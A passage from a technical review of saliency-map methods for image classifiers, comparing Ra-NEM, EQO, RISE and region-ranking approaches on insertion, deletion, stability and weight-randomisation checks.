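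$$\ell = -\,\Phi_c\big(x \text{ with only } \text{top}_k(a+g) \text{ visible}\big)$$

where $\Phi_c$ is the probability of the predicted class $c$, and $g$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. With this kind of noise, taking the top $k$ pixels is the same as drawing $k$ pixels without replacement, with the odds set by their scores. Pixels near the cut-off are sometimes visible and sometimes hidden.

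Choosing the top $k$ pixels is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient. Ra-NEM therefore computes the output with a hard mask but calculates the gradient as if the cut-off were a smooth slope. Each training image gets six values of $k$, one from each sixth of the range from 1 to 50,176. The final score on ResNet50 was 0.607 with six values and 0.520 with one.

Ra-NEM randomly makes the hidden pixels black, blurred or noisy, but always keeps the top $k$ visible. The paper's own version of deletion, which removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, also keeps them. So despite the paper's title, Ra-NEM never trains on images that have lost their most important pixels.

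The second network takes the classifier's internal representations as input and leaves the classifier unchanged. Training on 10,000 images took about 12 minutes for ResNet50, after which each map took a few milliseconds. Møller and colleagues tested the maps on 1,000 other ImageNet images. They subtracted the deletion score, measured by replacing pixels with zeros, from the insertion score, measured by restoring pixels to a blurred image.

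| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | RISE, 0.568 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | NEMt, 0.440 |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | Integrated gradients, 0.456 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | RISE, 0.532 |

NEMt is an earlier method of the same type that selects important pixels without ranking them. The paper's text gives Ra-NEM's lead over NEMt on ConvNeXt as 0.095, but the table shows 0.028.

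These scores probably use ordinary deletion rather than the version in the equation, because RISE's original insertion and deletion scores on ResNet50 differ by a similar amount, 0.619. If so, Ra-NEM does well partly on a test it was not trained for. It also does well on a separate measure, the share of the image that must be blacked out before the predicted class changes. On ResNet50, this averaged 17% when pixels were blacked out in Ra-NEM's order, compared with 24% for RISE and 31% for integrated gradients.

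### Two further checks on Ra-NEM

Møller and colleagues also measured how much adding a little noise to the image changes the maps. Ra-NEM was the most stable method on average, with a sensitivity of 0.152 against 0.189 for the runner-up, although other methods were more stable on ResNet50 and ConvNeXt.

The second check randomises the classifier's weights and compares the maps produced before and after. If the maps depend on what the classifier learned, the two sets should be unrelated. Ra-NEM's average rank correlation was 0.051, close to the ideal of zero. Møller and colleagues conclude that the method has not simply learned to outline the object.

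That conclusion goes too far, because Ra-NEM's second network receives only the classifier's internal representations, and randomising the classifier's weights scrambles them. If the network had learned to outline objects from those representations, its maps would break down in the same way and it would still pass the check. Møller and colleagues call the result unsurprising for this reason.

Ra-NEM's maps are often finer than those of other masking methods. In one photograph of a hammer, the map marks the shaft and the outline of the head, and the paper takes this to mean that the classifier hardly needs the rest of the head. But an outline on a plain background can also reveal the shape of the missing part. In the worst cases, the maps mark the wrong object or, on VGG16, swap the foreground and the background.

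### Why the two studies differ

The studies used different checks, so their results do not contradict each other. Nobody has reported a black-picture test or a $\rho$ for Ra-NEM. Zhang and McMillan ran the weight randomisation check only on their IBM maps, not on the unrestricted ones. Stability under noise and sensitivity to the weights don't show whether a masked image activates the classifier in an unusual way.

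EQO also has more freedom than Ra-NEM, because it fits a value for every pixel of a single image. Ra-NEM must use one set of weights for all images, which makes it harder to tailor a pattern to each. This may also be why it did worse than RISE on VGG16, whereas unrestricted EQO had the best insertion score everywhere. Møller and colleagues likewise suspect that Ra-NEM sometimes marks the wrong area because it predicts the map without optimising it for the individual image.

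Hard masks may matter too, because they can't blend a pixel with the baseline. When Zhang and McMillan replaced the soft masks in EQO with hard ones, with VM switched on, the insertion score on VGG16 dropped from 0.512 to 0.128. Variety in the baseline is a less likely explanation. EQO also varies its baseline, using a new random colour at every step of the search, and Ra-NEM scored nearly the same on ConvNeXt when trained with only one kind of filling.

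### Ranking regions instead of pixels

Schinagl and colleagues also train a network on the two scores. They warn that the network could exploit fine, pixel-level artefacts that target the weaknesses of a particular architecture. They therefore rank the squares of a grid during training, changing its size and position at random, and penalise isolated peaks. Unlike Ra-NEM, their training includes ordinary deletion.

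These maps follow the outlines of objects. On ImageNet images with outlined objects, their overlap with the object was 0.667, against 0.586 and 0.535 for two methods that do not optimise the scores. The method of Walker and colleagues, which optimises image patches one image at a time, reached 0.702. So direct optimisation can also produce maps shaped like objects when it is restricted to larger regions. The comparison does not show that a whole object scores better than its discriminative parts, because neither team tested maps restricted to those parts.

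Part of the maps' shape may come from the network that makes them. Schinagl and colleagues build theirs on DINOv3, a large image model trained separately from the classifier. They retrained the classifier on pictures of sunglasses with a small white circle added, and it learned to rely on the circle. The map-making network, trained for the old classifier, still marked the usual features of sunglasses. The maps moved to the circle only after a few steps of optimisation against the new classifier.

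Another approach is to search through the regions directly. A greedy search repeatedly adds whichever region raises the score most. With 64 regions this takes 2,080 runs of the network per image, but with 50,176 pixels it would take more than a billion. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, point out that the greedy order can miss regions that are useful only in combination. They instead sample many sets of regions of a fixed size, keep the best and sample more sets like them. In one example, a vision-language model wrongly answered "yes" to a question about a picture. Starting the ranking with the best set raised the insertion score for that answer from 0.772 to 0.889.
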